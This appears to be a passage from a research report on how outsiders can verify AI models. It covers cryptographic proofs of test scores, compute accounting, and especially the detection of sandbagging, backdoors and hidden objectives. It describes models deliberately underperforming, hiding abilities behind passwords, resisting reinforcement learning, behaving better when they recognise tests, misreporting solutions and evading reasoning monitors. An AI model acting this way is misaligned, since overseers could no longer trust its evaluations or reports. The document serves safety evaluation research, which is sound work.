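### Proving a test score

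*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how to turn proofs of individual answers into a proof of a benchmark score. A developer fixes its private weights, runs the model on a public dataset, proves each output, and packages the proofs with the resulting accuracy or fairness score. South and colleagues demonstrated this on a sample of real models, but the computation required depended heavily on the model.

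FlashProve could make a simple test of a very large model practical. Suppose an evaluator has 200 multiple-choice questions, each with a one-letter answer and no longer than 1,024 tokens. Generating the proofs would take about 33 minutes, in nine batches of 223 seconds each. The proofs would fill almost 4 GB and take nearly an hour to check.

Many of the most informative tests don't fit this pattern. For example, FlashProve can't yet prove what happened when a model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated network, because the model reads and writes far more than 1,024 tokens and the outcome also depends on software outside the model.

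Anthropic also suggests proving that a model tried something and failed. For example, before releasing a software patch, a developer might prove that a particular model had used at least a million tokens to look for flaws and found none. At 110 tokens per second, one GPU could prove that much work in about two and a half hours, though only in short pieces. Customers would learn how much text the model had processed, but not whether it had searched well or reported everything it found.

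Unlike an enclave, a FlashProve proof protects only the developer's secrets. The developer sees the evaluator's questions because it has to run the model on them. An evaluator who wants to reuse a secret test would still need a contract or an enclave.

### Cheaper ways to detect a swapped model

An outsider who only wants to know whether a provider has swapped the model can use a statistical test. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes one that needs only the text of the replies. The auditor sends prompts to the service and uses its own copy of the advertised model to calculate how likely that model was to write each token in the replies. If another model wrote them, some of the tokens may be ones the advertised model was unlikely to choose.

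Such tests have trouble detecting small amounts of cheating. If a provider swaps the model for 1% of requests, an auditor has to send about 300 requests to have a 95% chance of getting even one reply from the substitute model, and the test still has to recognise it.

Honest providers also run the same model in different ways. They may change how randomly it picks words, penalise repetition or add instructions that the auditor can't see, often without documenting these changes. An auditor who compares the service with only one reference setup may mistake these differences for a different model.

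*TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider give the auditor hashes based on the model's internal activity, and someone with the same model can check whether they roughly match. This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but it needs the provider's cooperation.

Both methods require a copy of the weights, so they suit downloadable models that several companies host. As Song points out, customers of a closed model don't have the weights and often can't see the full prompt or the random numbers used in sampling. An outside evaluator with white-box access could run the comparison for them, but customers would have to trust the evaluator's result.

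### From a test score to today's reply

Suppose a developer wants to convince a customer that model *C* scored *s* on test *T* and that today's reply came from *C*. The customer would also like to conclude that the reply came from a safe model. That conclusion depends on many separate steps in the argument.

| Link | Does the mathematics cover it? | What else the customer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The tested and served models have the same weights | Yes, if both proofs use the same commitment | A trustworthy public copy of *C* |
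| *C* gave these answers to the questions in *T* | Yes, within the system's limits | A published hash of the questions |
| The answers add up to *s* | Yes, if a fixed program marks them | A check on the marking, if people or another model did it |
| Today's reply came from *C* | Yes, for the tokens that the proof checks | The full input, including hidden instructions |
| The developer didn't test several models and report the best result | No | A register of all attempts |
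| *T* was a good test | No | Expert review of the questions and elicitation |
| *C*'s training was acceptable | No | Training data and records |
| *C* behaves the same way outside the test | No | Evidence from real use and from inside the model |
| The developer has no undeclared models | No | Records of computing use |

The input is easy to overlook, but the same weights can behave very differently under different instructions. A developer might test *C* with a hidden instruction to refuse all questions about biology, then drop that instruction when serving customers, and the commitment would match in both cases. Solberg therefore requires the checker to see every token of the input. FlashProve-Next would instead have the provider commit to its hidden instructions in advance, so that they stay secret but the provider can't change them unnoticed.

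Filters and other safeguards that run outside the model also need their own evidence. A proof about *C* can't show whether a filter blocked one of *C*'s replies.

A proof that a model produced certain answers on a test is valid regardless of how the developer trained the model. The developer may have trained it on the test's answers, or taught it to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Researchers have proposed proofs that also cover training, but these aren't yet practical for frontier models.

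Like attestation, a cryptographic proof rules out a substituted model, so it strengthens the evidence from a passed test by the same amount. It also adds as little as attestation does if the model underperforms on purpose.

### Why undeclared models need other evidence

A developer could commit to its public model, prove that the model scored low on a test of dangerous biology, and attach a valid proof to every reply, while its staff used a more capable model that it had never declared. Proving more replies wouldn't help, because the proofs would cover only the public model.

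As in Harack and colleagues' comparison with nuclear weapons, no demonstration can prove that a developer has no undeclared model. But every large model needs time on many specialised chips, and a developer can account for that time. If outsiders know how many chips a company has and what each one was doing, it is harder for the company to hide an undeclared model.

Proofs of inference could provide part of that account. 孙 describes a proposal for regulators to require proof that a company used its chips to serve existing models during a certain period. The company could still have trained another model on other chips meanwhile. Proving all inference would also be impractical, because the proofs take 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, so each chip running a model would need 72 more to prove its work.

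*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes checking samples instead. Devices on the network cables record the data going into and out of the chips, and the company commits to these records before it knows which ones the verifier will examine. The verifier then picks some at random and repeats the calculations on isolated machines. About 300 random checks would probably expose a company that had falsified 1% of its records. The proposal keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second option in case they mature.

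A worked example, again with invented numbers, shows what such records could rule out. A company has 100,000 chips, and verified records explain 85% of their time. The unexplained time equals 15,000 chips running continuously. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, they would need

10^26 / (15,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.7 × 10^7 seconds

or a little over six months, to reach the 10^26 operations at which the American state laws begin to apply. A verifier who checked the records every month could therefore be fairly confident that no training run of that size had started and finished on those chips since the last check.

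The same records would be much weaker evidence that the company hadn't run a smaller project. Retraining an existing model to remove its safeguards or add a dangerous skill can take a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it originally, which would easily fit into the unexplained 15%. The company might also rent chips elsewhere or own some it hasn't disclosed. Investigators would need other evidence to find those chips, such as purchase records, electricity use, inspections and reports from employees.

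In the blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. If countries agreed to pause training today, David expects they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools for checking what chips are doing would let some of those data centres reopen.

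## Can outsiders tell when a model is hiding what it can do?

Records of computing use might expose a model that a company never declared, but they can't reveal an ability that a declared model hides by deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because testers have to compare the model's performance with what it can really do, which they may not know.

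### Who arranged the failure?

A developer can deliberately make its model fail, or the model can hold back without anyone at the company intending it. Different checks help in each case.

| Why the model fails | Attestation or cryptographic proof | Secret questions | Records and interviews | Further training by the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer supplies a weaker copy | Helps, if customers check that they get the same model | No help | Help | No help |
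| The developer trains the model to fail the test's questions | No help | Help | Help | Helps |
| The developer trains the model to hide an ability unless it sees a secret phrase | No help | No help | Help | Often helps |
| The model holds back by itself | No help | No help | Help only if someone noticed | Often helps |

Most early evidence that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, came from researchers instructing them to do so. Teun van der Weij and colleagues brought the term into AI testing with their 2024 paper *AI Sandbagging*. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that leading models could underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while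 maintaining their general performance. This result didn't show that models would choose to sandbag without being told to.

Later experiments gave models a reason to underperform instead of telling them to. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes one in which the model had the goal of advancing mathematics and learned that its developer wouldn't deploy it if it got more than half the questions right. It scored worse than it did without that information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately underperformed to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. These cases are closer to a model holding back on its own, though Apollo also found that the goals testers wrote into the instructions strongly affected how deceptive the model was.

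### Why a perfect imitation defeats the test

Suppose a capable model answers every test question exactly as a weaker model would. The evaluator then gets the same record from both. Models' answers vary from run to run, so the argument has to be about probabilities:

P(record | capable but hiding) = P(record | not capable)

If every possible test record is equally probable whether the model lacks a capability or is hiding it, the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the test can't change anyone's mind. Asking more questions or proving that the record is genuine doesn't help. Better statistics don't help either, because any score or verdict calculated from the record is also equally probable in both cases.

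Not every capable model would hide its ability this well. But if a share *h* of capable models could imitate a weaker one perfectly, the ratio for a pass can't exceed 1/*h*, the same limit given earlier for substituted models. If one in five could, the ratio is at most 5, even if the test always catches the other four.

Seth and Sankarapu use a version of this argument against relying on behavioural tests, including those with improved elicitation. But the argument depends on four assumptions, and evaluators can challenge each of them.

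A model that hides its ability by imitating a weaker model can leave traces if the imitation is crude. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that neuropsychologists use on people who may be faking an impairment. On 200 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 50 right by guessing. Guessing would produce a score of 35 or lower less than one time in a hundred, so a score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when researchers told small models to underperform, the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead. *Option-Order Randomisation* reports that Llama-3-8B chose option E 32% of the time and option F 26%. That pattern is also suspicious, but a model that copied a real weaker model's answers would show neither sign.

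The argument also assumes that the model hides its ability whenever that ability matters to the evaluator. A model that holds back only in tests may reveal the ability in everyday work, which METR also considered, but that work might not include any dangerous biology.

The last two assumptions are that the evaluator sees only the model's behaviour and never changes the model. Two models can give the same answer through different internal processes, and they may respond differently to training. An evaluator with white-box access can look for both differences.

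### A proof that some hidden behaviour can't be found by asking

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an evaluator who asks many clever questions can still fail to expose behaviour that a dishonest trainer has hidden in a model.

The theorem concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. For any training method, a dishonest trainer can make a version of the model with a backdoor, which lets someone with a secret key change the model's answer by slightly altering an input. Even if a tester without the key can question both the original and the backdoored version, choosing each question after seeing the previous answers, it is computationally infeasible for the tester to find a single input on which the two versions differ. Seeing examples of altered inputs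 doesn't help the tester make new ones.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. Much of modern cryptography depends on these functions, which are easy to calculate but which no efficient method can reverse. A tester with unlimited time could still reverse one by trying every input.

If the original is a weak model and the key unlocks a dangerous ability, no feasible black-box test will reveal that ability in the altered version. The identical-record argument covers only the questions that someone asked, but this theorem also rules out finding the ability through any practical search for better questions. However, the theorem assumes that someone planted the backdoor on purpose, so it doesn't show how well a model could hide an ability by itself.

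It also doesn't show that looking inside a large language model is hopeless. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that full access to the weights and training data can fail to reveal a backdoor, but only for two simple kinds of network. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) found that if a developer plants a trigger only through the labels on its training examples, an evaluator with the weights can work out the rule behind the trigger, using no more labelled examples than the developer used. This is because if ordinary training could teach the rule to the model, it could also teach the rule to the evaluator's copy. Experiments on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters were consistent with this. However, the evaluator needs examples that set off the trigger, and one who has only just begun to suspect a backdoor may not have any.

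### How a team of auditors did in practice

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well evaluators could detect hidden abilities under realistic conditions. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to identify which were sandbagging and on which tests.

The red team trained two of the models to imitate a weaker model unless a password appeared. The password let the researchers confirm that these two models still had their full abilities. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test. The other three models were benign and could score at most five points below the originals. The red team could give any of the models harmless quirks to cause false alarms.

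The blue team spent 160 person-hours on the first phase. It could read transcripts, change prompts, study the models' activations and compare each model with a small one it knew was honest. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to assign each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, and each benign model no more than 50%.

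| Model | What it really was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of test | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

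The blue team classified only one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers.

In the first phase the team accused one of the two sandbagging models and all three benign ones, so it was half as likely to accuse a sandbagging model as a benign one. Five models are far too few for a reliable ratio, and the rules for winning may have pushed the team to exaggerate its confidence. The team had done better in an earlier 40-hour trial game with simpler models, where it caught one of two sandbaggers and accused none of the benign models.

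Yew's result shows how much expectations can mislead an evaluator. Yew was a copy of the small honest model with extra layers that did nothing. It looked like a larger model, so the blue team expected it to perform better and took its ordinary mistakes as signs of sandbagging.

### Prompts, internal signals and training compared

The methods needed different kinds of access and failed in different ways.

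| Method | Access needed | Sandbagging models | Benign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Answers and written reasoning | Nothing suspicious in Cedar; repeated tool failures in Oak | Quirks and honest mistakes looked deliberate |
| Trying different prompts | Control of the model's instructions | Oak gained 8 points on hacking; Cedar gained less than some benign models | Often gained as much or more |
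| Deception probes | Activations | High scores for Cedar; no use on Oak | False alarms for Baobab and Maple |
| Adding noise to the weights | Weights | Small, unreliable gains | No clear way to tell hidden ability from ordinary poor elicitation |
| Training on one correct answer to the same test | Weights, or a service that trains the model | Restored the full hidden ability of both | Some gains, including 10 points for Baobab on science |
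| Training on a different test | The same | Worked on Cedar, not on Oak | The honest comparison model also gained |

The blue team relied heavily on prompts in the first phase, expecting that one might unlock a hidden ability and produce an unusually large gain. But benign models also improved, sometimes after apparently irrelevant prompts, and different models responded to different prompts. The team never found a principled way to tell which gains were suspicious.

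Asking a model directly isn't reliable either. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked both ordinary models and models from the game eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Among the ordinary models, Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three questions, a smaller Llama model on six, and three others on none.

Deception probes are simple classifiers that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's activations. They correctly warned about Cedar in the first phase, but the team couldn't confirm what the probes were detecting and gave them little weight. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) noted that probes vary in performance between models and generalise poorly to different kinds of deception.

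Adding random noise to a model's weights may disrupt whatever holds an ability back before it destroys the ability itself. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that noise consistently raised the scores of models that researchers had told to underperform. Taylor and colleagues tried this on Cedar and Oak after the game. The best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 times on tasks where they were performing well. That difference is too small and inconsistent to show that a model is sandbagging.

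### Why training can reveal what prompts can't

Cedar was trained to imitate a weaker model on almost any input without the password, so most new prompts produced the same imitation. Further training can remove this behavior because, unlike a new prompt, it changes the model's weights.

The blue team picked a question the suspect model had struggled with, took a correct answer from a much stronger model, and trained the suspect model on that answer repeatedly. It then gave the suspect model the rest of the test. One example can't teach a model much science or programming, but it may be enough to make the model use a skill it already has.

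This worked on Cedar across several tests, and Cedar scored higher than it did with the password. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking task. When the researchers trained Oak on that task after the game, its score rose by about 35 points, whereas the password raised it by only 13. A gain after training therefore doesn't measure how much a model was hiding, because part of the gain may be an improvement that an honest model would also have made.

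That is why training worked better for bringing out abilities than for identifying sandbaggers. But bringing out a dangerous ability is enough to refute a claim that the model lacks it. If the model can do the task after training on one example, the developer should treat it as having the ability, whatever kept the first score low. The model's intent matters more when the question is whether it has a hidden objective.

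In the earlier invented example, half of the dangerous models sandbagged so well that a pass raised an outsider's confidence only from 80% to about 88%, even with attestation. Suppose training on correct examples exposes nine in ten of those models, and an exposed model then passes only 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass rises from 1.8 to about 6.7, and a pass now raises the outsider's confidence to about 96%.

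### When further training fails

Someone has to supply correct examples for the training, which is easy for multiple-choice questions and much harder for open-ended research, where nobody may know what the best answer looks like. Training on a different task may not help. Oak sandbagged only on hacking tasks, and training it on reasoning or ordinary programming did nothing to restore its hacking ability.

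Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked examples. The model makes several attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. But if the model never makes a good attempt, there is nothing to reinforce. A model that answers correctly once in a thousand attempts, and makes eight attempts at each question, will produce a correct answer for only about 0.8% of questions, whereas worked examples supply one for every question they cover.

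In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) confirmed that a model can resist reinforcement learning in this way. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters to underperform on biology questions when it saw a sign that it was being evaluated. Reinforcement learning improved its accuracy in other contexts, but its accuracy in the apparent evaluation fell. Training on worked examples overcame this resistance, raising accuracy in the apparent evaluation from 80% to 98% in ten steps. On a programming test, examples from a much smaller model were enough once the researchers had filtered them for quality, so an evaluator doesn't always need a stronger model than the one under suspicion.

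The amount of additional training also affects whether a model reveals what it can do. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test model built to make its hidden knowledge hard to elicit. The model withheld software flaws despite repeated prompting and six times the planned amount of unrelated training, but began reporting them again at eight times the planned amount. With still more training, its answers became incoherent.

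Training can also damage an honest model's abilities. In the same study, the original model found 71% of the hard flaws before the planned amount of unrelated training and only 32% afterwards. A low score after training may therefore mean that the training damaged the ability, so the evaluator should also check that the model still does well on easier tasks.

Taylor and colleagues warn that a capable model might also perform well whenever it recognises training, to avoid having its behaviour changed, and keep sandbagging on tasks where nobody can check the answers. Their own test models only followed a fixed rule they had learned, so models that sandbag strategically may be harder to expose. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest developer could, in theory, rewrite any neural network so that ordinary training leaves it unchanged, though an evaluator would probably notice a model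 that couldn't learn anything.

### What is known about current models

Developers mostly look for sandbagging by reading what their models write. A summary titled *Sandbagging* describes how Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 test transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview for signs such as deliberate inaccuracy. Of these, 597 were biology transcripts from a version without the usual refusals, because a refusal can look like underperformance. Anthropic reported finding no sandbagging in its monitoring of the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

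That is reassuring if sandbagging models reveal what they are doing in their written reasoning, and so far they often have. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 2,419 answers in which models had underperformed. In 99.3% of them, the written reasoning discussed the evaluation, and replacing that reasoning with a normal version restored the correct answer. A model can also sandbag without leaving such a trace, as Cedar did, although its trainers had taught it to.

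Reading a model's written reasoning is a less reassuring check with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to write anything incriminating. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's conclusion that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was very worried that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks it didn't like. This is one employee's suspicion, not a test result, but OpenAI's usual monitoring couldn't confirm it or rule it out. OpenAI called for auditing methods that go beyond written reasoning.

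Jang and colleagues tested whether several leading models would sandbag, with and without encouragement. Newer models have since replaced most of them. When told only that they were in training, the models mostly answered honestly or held back for safety reasons. When the prompt also supplied a motive and a strategy, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. Many models reasoned about how their answers would affect their training but didn't act on that reasoning. The results are mildly reassuring about the models' inclinations at the time, but they show that the models could already sandbag.

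### Training a model without taking it away

Further training normally requires either the weights or access to a training service that the developer runs. A service keeps the weights secret, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to train the right model with the right settings. The developer also sees the evaluator's examples.

A secure enclave could avoid both problems. Seth and Sankarapu want comparisons before and after training to become a standard kind of evidence, and an enclave could produce one like this:

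1. The evaluator writes a program that tests the model, trains a temporary copy on correct examples and tests it again. Both sides approve the program.
2. The developer loads the model, and the evaluator loads the examples and a separate set of test questions.
3. The program repeats the training at several preset doses, and includes some easier tasks to detect damage.
4. The enclave releases only the scores, signed together with hashes of the model, the program and the evaluator's files. It then deletes the trained copies, which may be more dangerous than the original.

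Approving all the doses at once would avoid a joint meeting before every run. The test questions have to differ from the training examples, or the model could just repeat them. In the auditing game, most models scored close to perfect at tic-tac-toe after training on one winning game, because the opponent always made the same moves. The evaluator should also run the program on a model known to be honest, to see how large a gain is normal.

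Training a model takes much more memory than using it to answer questions, which is a problem for an enclave that can barely hold a frontier model. Updating only a small set of added weights, as Jang and colleagues did, takes less memory.

An embedded evaluator could do the same work with the company's own training tools and change the approach after each result. The evaluator could also check saved versions of the model for an ability that suddenly disappeared, and search the training data for a secret phrase. If the developer had planted a trigger through labels and the search found enough examples of it, Kaneko's result suggests the evaluator could reconstruct the rule behind it. The public would still have to trust the evaluator's account. To combine the two arrangements, the embedded evaluator could find out which training works, then run the final version in an enclave that publishes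 the scores.

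## Can outsiders tell whether a model has hidden goals?

An evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding an ability can train it on a few correct answers and see whether its score rises. This test doesn't work for a hidden goal because there is no score to raise, the evaluator usually doesn't know which goal to look for, and training a model to pursue a bad goal may give it that goal.

A hidden goal may also affect behaviour very rarely. A model with the goal of influencing its successors might behave perfectly until someone asked it to help train one. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 100,000. By the 3/*n* rule, an evaluator would need about 300,000 trials without sabotage to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. If a company gave this model a million tasks a week, the model would sabotage about ten of them.

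Even when an evaluator catches bad behaviour, the cause may be unclear. An agent that deletes a log file may be hiding what it did or freeing up disk space. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which circumstances drove its decision.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a reason to expect that good behaviour in tests won't always carry over to real work. Training rewards an agent for finishing tasks and penalises it when a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule pays on average if

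extra reward > chance of detection × penalty

As an invented example, suppose an agent earns 10 extra points for breaking a rule and loses 50 if caught. If the monitor catches 10% of violations, the average penalty is 5 points per violation, so training rewards breaking the rule. The developer can add alignment training that rewards obedience. But Baum argues that an agent able to recognise alignment training can learn to obey the rules there and keep breaking them in ordinary tasks. The developer would see good results on its alignment tests and might sincerely believe them. This argument about incentives shows how the problem could arise, but not how common it is.

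### How much does test awareness change behaviour?

Anthropic's audits suggest that awareness of being tested increasingly affects how its models behave. According to cheema, the share of audit transcripts in which this awareness influenced a real choice rose from 32% for Opus 5 to 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These figures exclude transcripts in which the model recognised the test but showed no sign of acting on it, so awareness itself may be more common.

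To find out whether awareness of being tested makes a model behave better or worse, researchers have to vary what the model believes and compare the results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that tempts models to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra sentence: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

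| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a clean test is much weaker evidence that a model is honest. A model that cheats 34% of the time would have five clean runs in a row about 13% of the time (0.66^5). A model that never cheats would always have them, so the likelihood ratio for five clean runs is about 8. If awareness cuts the cheating rate to 7%, a cheating model would have five clean runs about 70% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.4. An outsider who was 80% confident that the model was honest would become 97% confident in the first case and 85% confident in the second.

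Fable 5.2 had also cheated far less than other models across most of peralice's own benchmark, which at first suggested that Anthropic might have solved the problem. A closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed some of its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. It also exploited a flaw in a separate task that nobody had designed as a trap.

Other experiments found no such effect. *scheming evals mislead in both directions* reports that models in tests for in-context scheming acted about the same whether they believed they were being tested or in real use. Google DeepMind and the research group LASR reported the same result at about the same time. But the automated detectors in these tests were unreliable in ways that became clear only when a person read the transcripts, which casts some doubt on this finding too.

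The results may differ because cheating on a programming task and scheming against a developer are different behaviours, or because newer models are better at recognising tests. A developer can't assume that an effect measured on one model or one kind of misbehaviour applies to another. The developer could run each alignment test with and without a cue that the situation is a test, and publish the rate of misbehaviour for each version.

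In its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR suspected that the company's alignment tests had missed more than the minor misbehaviour already known. It recommended further study of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises.

Models may behave better when they are being tested, but comparing them avoids part of this problem. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and found no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. That conclusion could hold even if testing improved all the models' behavior to a similar degree, but it doesn't establish that the risk from any of them is low.

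### The experiment with a planted objective

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the best-known attempt to measure whether investigators can find a hidden goal. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model.

The researchers planted the objective in stages. First they trained the model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, according to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of the flaws. It learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including exploiting flaws it had only read about. Further training taught it not to admit this.

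The four teams knew neither the objective nor how the model had acquired it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret.

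Seth and Sankarapu describe this as teams with interpretability tools outperforming a team without the data. But the three winning teams had both the data and the weights, so the experiment can't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. Searching the data was also unusually promising, because the documents nearly stated what the model had learned. The data would contain no such description of a goal that emerged by accident from thousands of ordinary training tasks.

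Three successes in three attempts are also consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%, since 0.37³ is about 5%. The teams had no model without a hidden goal to investigate, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. The later auditing game for sandbagging did include benign models, and in the first phase the blue team wrongly flagged all three as sandbagging.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues later built 56 models for *AuditBench* (2026), each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Some tools that worked well by themselves did little to help the agent. It did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. These tools need only black-box access. Hidden behaviours were easier to detect in models that had learned them from documents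 than in models that had learned them from examples, so the objective planted in the 2025 study may have been fairly easy to find.

Seth and Sankarapu cite AuditBench as a sign that evidence from inside a model is becoming practical. AuditBench only partly supports this, because the agent's best results didn't depend on seeing inside the model. They also cite a January 2026 study by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, whose title includes the claim that auditing before release "can catch an overt saboteur". That is encouraging, but an overt saboteur is much easier to catch than a model that misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks.

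### Looking for deception in a model's activations

A linear probe is one of the simplest tools for looking inside a model. At each layer, the model's activations are a list of thousands of numbers, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

Researchers build a deception probe by collecting honest and deceptive responses and choosing the probe's weights so that the deceptive ones score higher. The probe then flags any new response that scores above a chosen threshold.

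Researchers often measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Seth and Sankarapu cite values of 0.96 to 0.999 for deception probes, taken from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, February 2025).

That paper tested a single model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers trained their probes on simple material, such as instructions to be honest or deceptive and short role-playing scenes. They then tried the probes on more realistic cases in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests. The probes worked on some forms of deception they had not been trained on.

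The best probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. Seth and Sankarapu repeat this as a 1% false-positive rate but don't mention that the 1% applies to conversations unrelated to deception. Honest answers to suspicious-looking questions are harder for a probe to classify correctly, and an evaluator would see many of them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that their probes weren't yet good enough to be a robust defence.

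A probe doesn't carry over to a new model, because the numbers in the new model's activations have different meanings. Someone has to train a new probe on that model's own responses and measure its accuracy again. In the sandbagging game, a tougher test than the original paper's, deception probes worked on only one of the two sandbagging models and also raised false alarms.

Even an accurate probe is hard to use when deception is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 95% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones. In a million responses, it would flag 95 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so less than 1% of its warnings would be correct. It could still help an investigator decide which responses to read first.

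Nobody has confirmed examples of a frontier model pursuing a secret goal that it developed by itself, so researchers train probes on models that they have told to lie. These probes may therefore detect role-played lying rather than real deception. A model can also pursue a hidden goal without saying anything false, for example by putting more effort into some projects than others.

Anthropic is nevertheless relying more on internal evidence. Lindsey explains that models increasingly reason without writing down the steps, and that Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Monitors that read only a model's written reasoning will therefore miss more. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but its interpretability team says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Companies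 that know less about their models' internals have even less reason to rely on such evidence alone.

### Apollo's four claims about subversion

Whether a model has hidden goals is too broad a question for an evaluator to answer. The four claims that Apollo Research published in October 2026 concern only whether models try to subvert their developers' methods of aligning and controlling those models or their successors. Each claim requires different access, and Apollo argues that a developer must be able to make all four confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely.

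| Claim | What an evaluator would need | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training tasks, reward signals, saved versions of the model, records of how staff handled warning signs | The pressure may be slight and spread over many tasks |
| Strong tests suggest no tendency towards it | Released and unreleased models, freedom to design tests, internal activations | The model may recognise the tests |
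| The model never attempted it during internal use | Full logs of internal use, and staff who can explain them | Logs may be incomplete and attempts may look like accidents |
| Someone would notice subversive reasoning | The raw reasoning, the monitors, permission to stage attempts | The model may not write its reasoning down |

The access that OpenAI agreed to give Apollo covers much of this list. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, it includes selected models and saved versions, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems flagged. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims. But to support a claim that a model *never* attempted subversion, Apollo would also need to search the logs that the monitors passed as harmless, since the monitors could have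 missed an attempt.

An evaluator might use Baum's inequality to check the claim about training. For a sample of training tasks, the evaluator could work out whether breaking a safety rule would have earned more reward than following it, after allowing for how often the monitor missed violations. If 300 tasks chosen at random from 10,000 showed no such incentive, up to about 100 of the 10,000, or 1%, might still have one. The evaluator would also have to think of the violations a clever model could find.

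The saved versions of a model allow a different kind of check. Apollo and OpenAI developed a method for detecting models that care more about pleasing the grader than about doing the intended task. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, describes how it works:

1. Take versions of the model from different points in its reinforcement learning.
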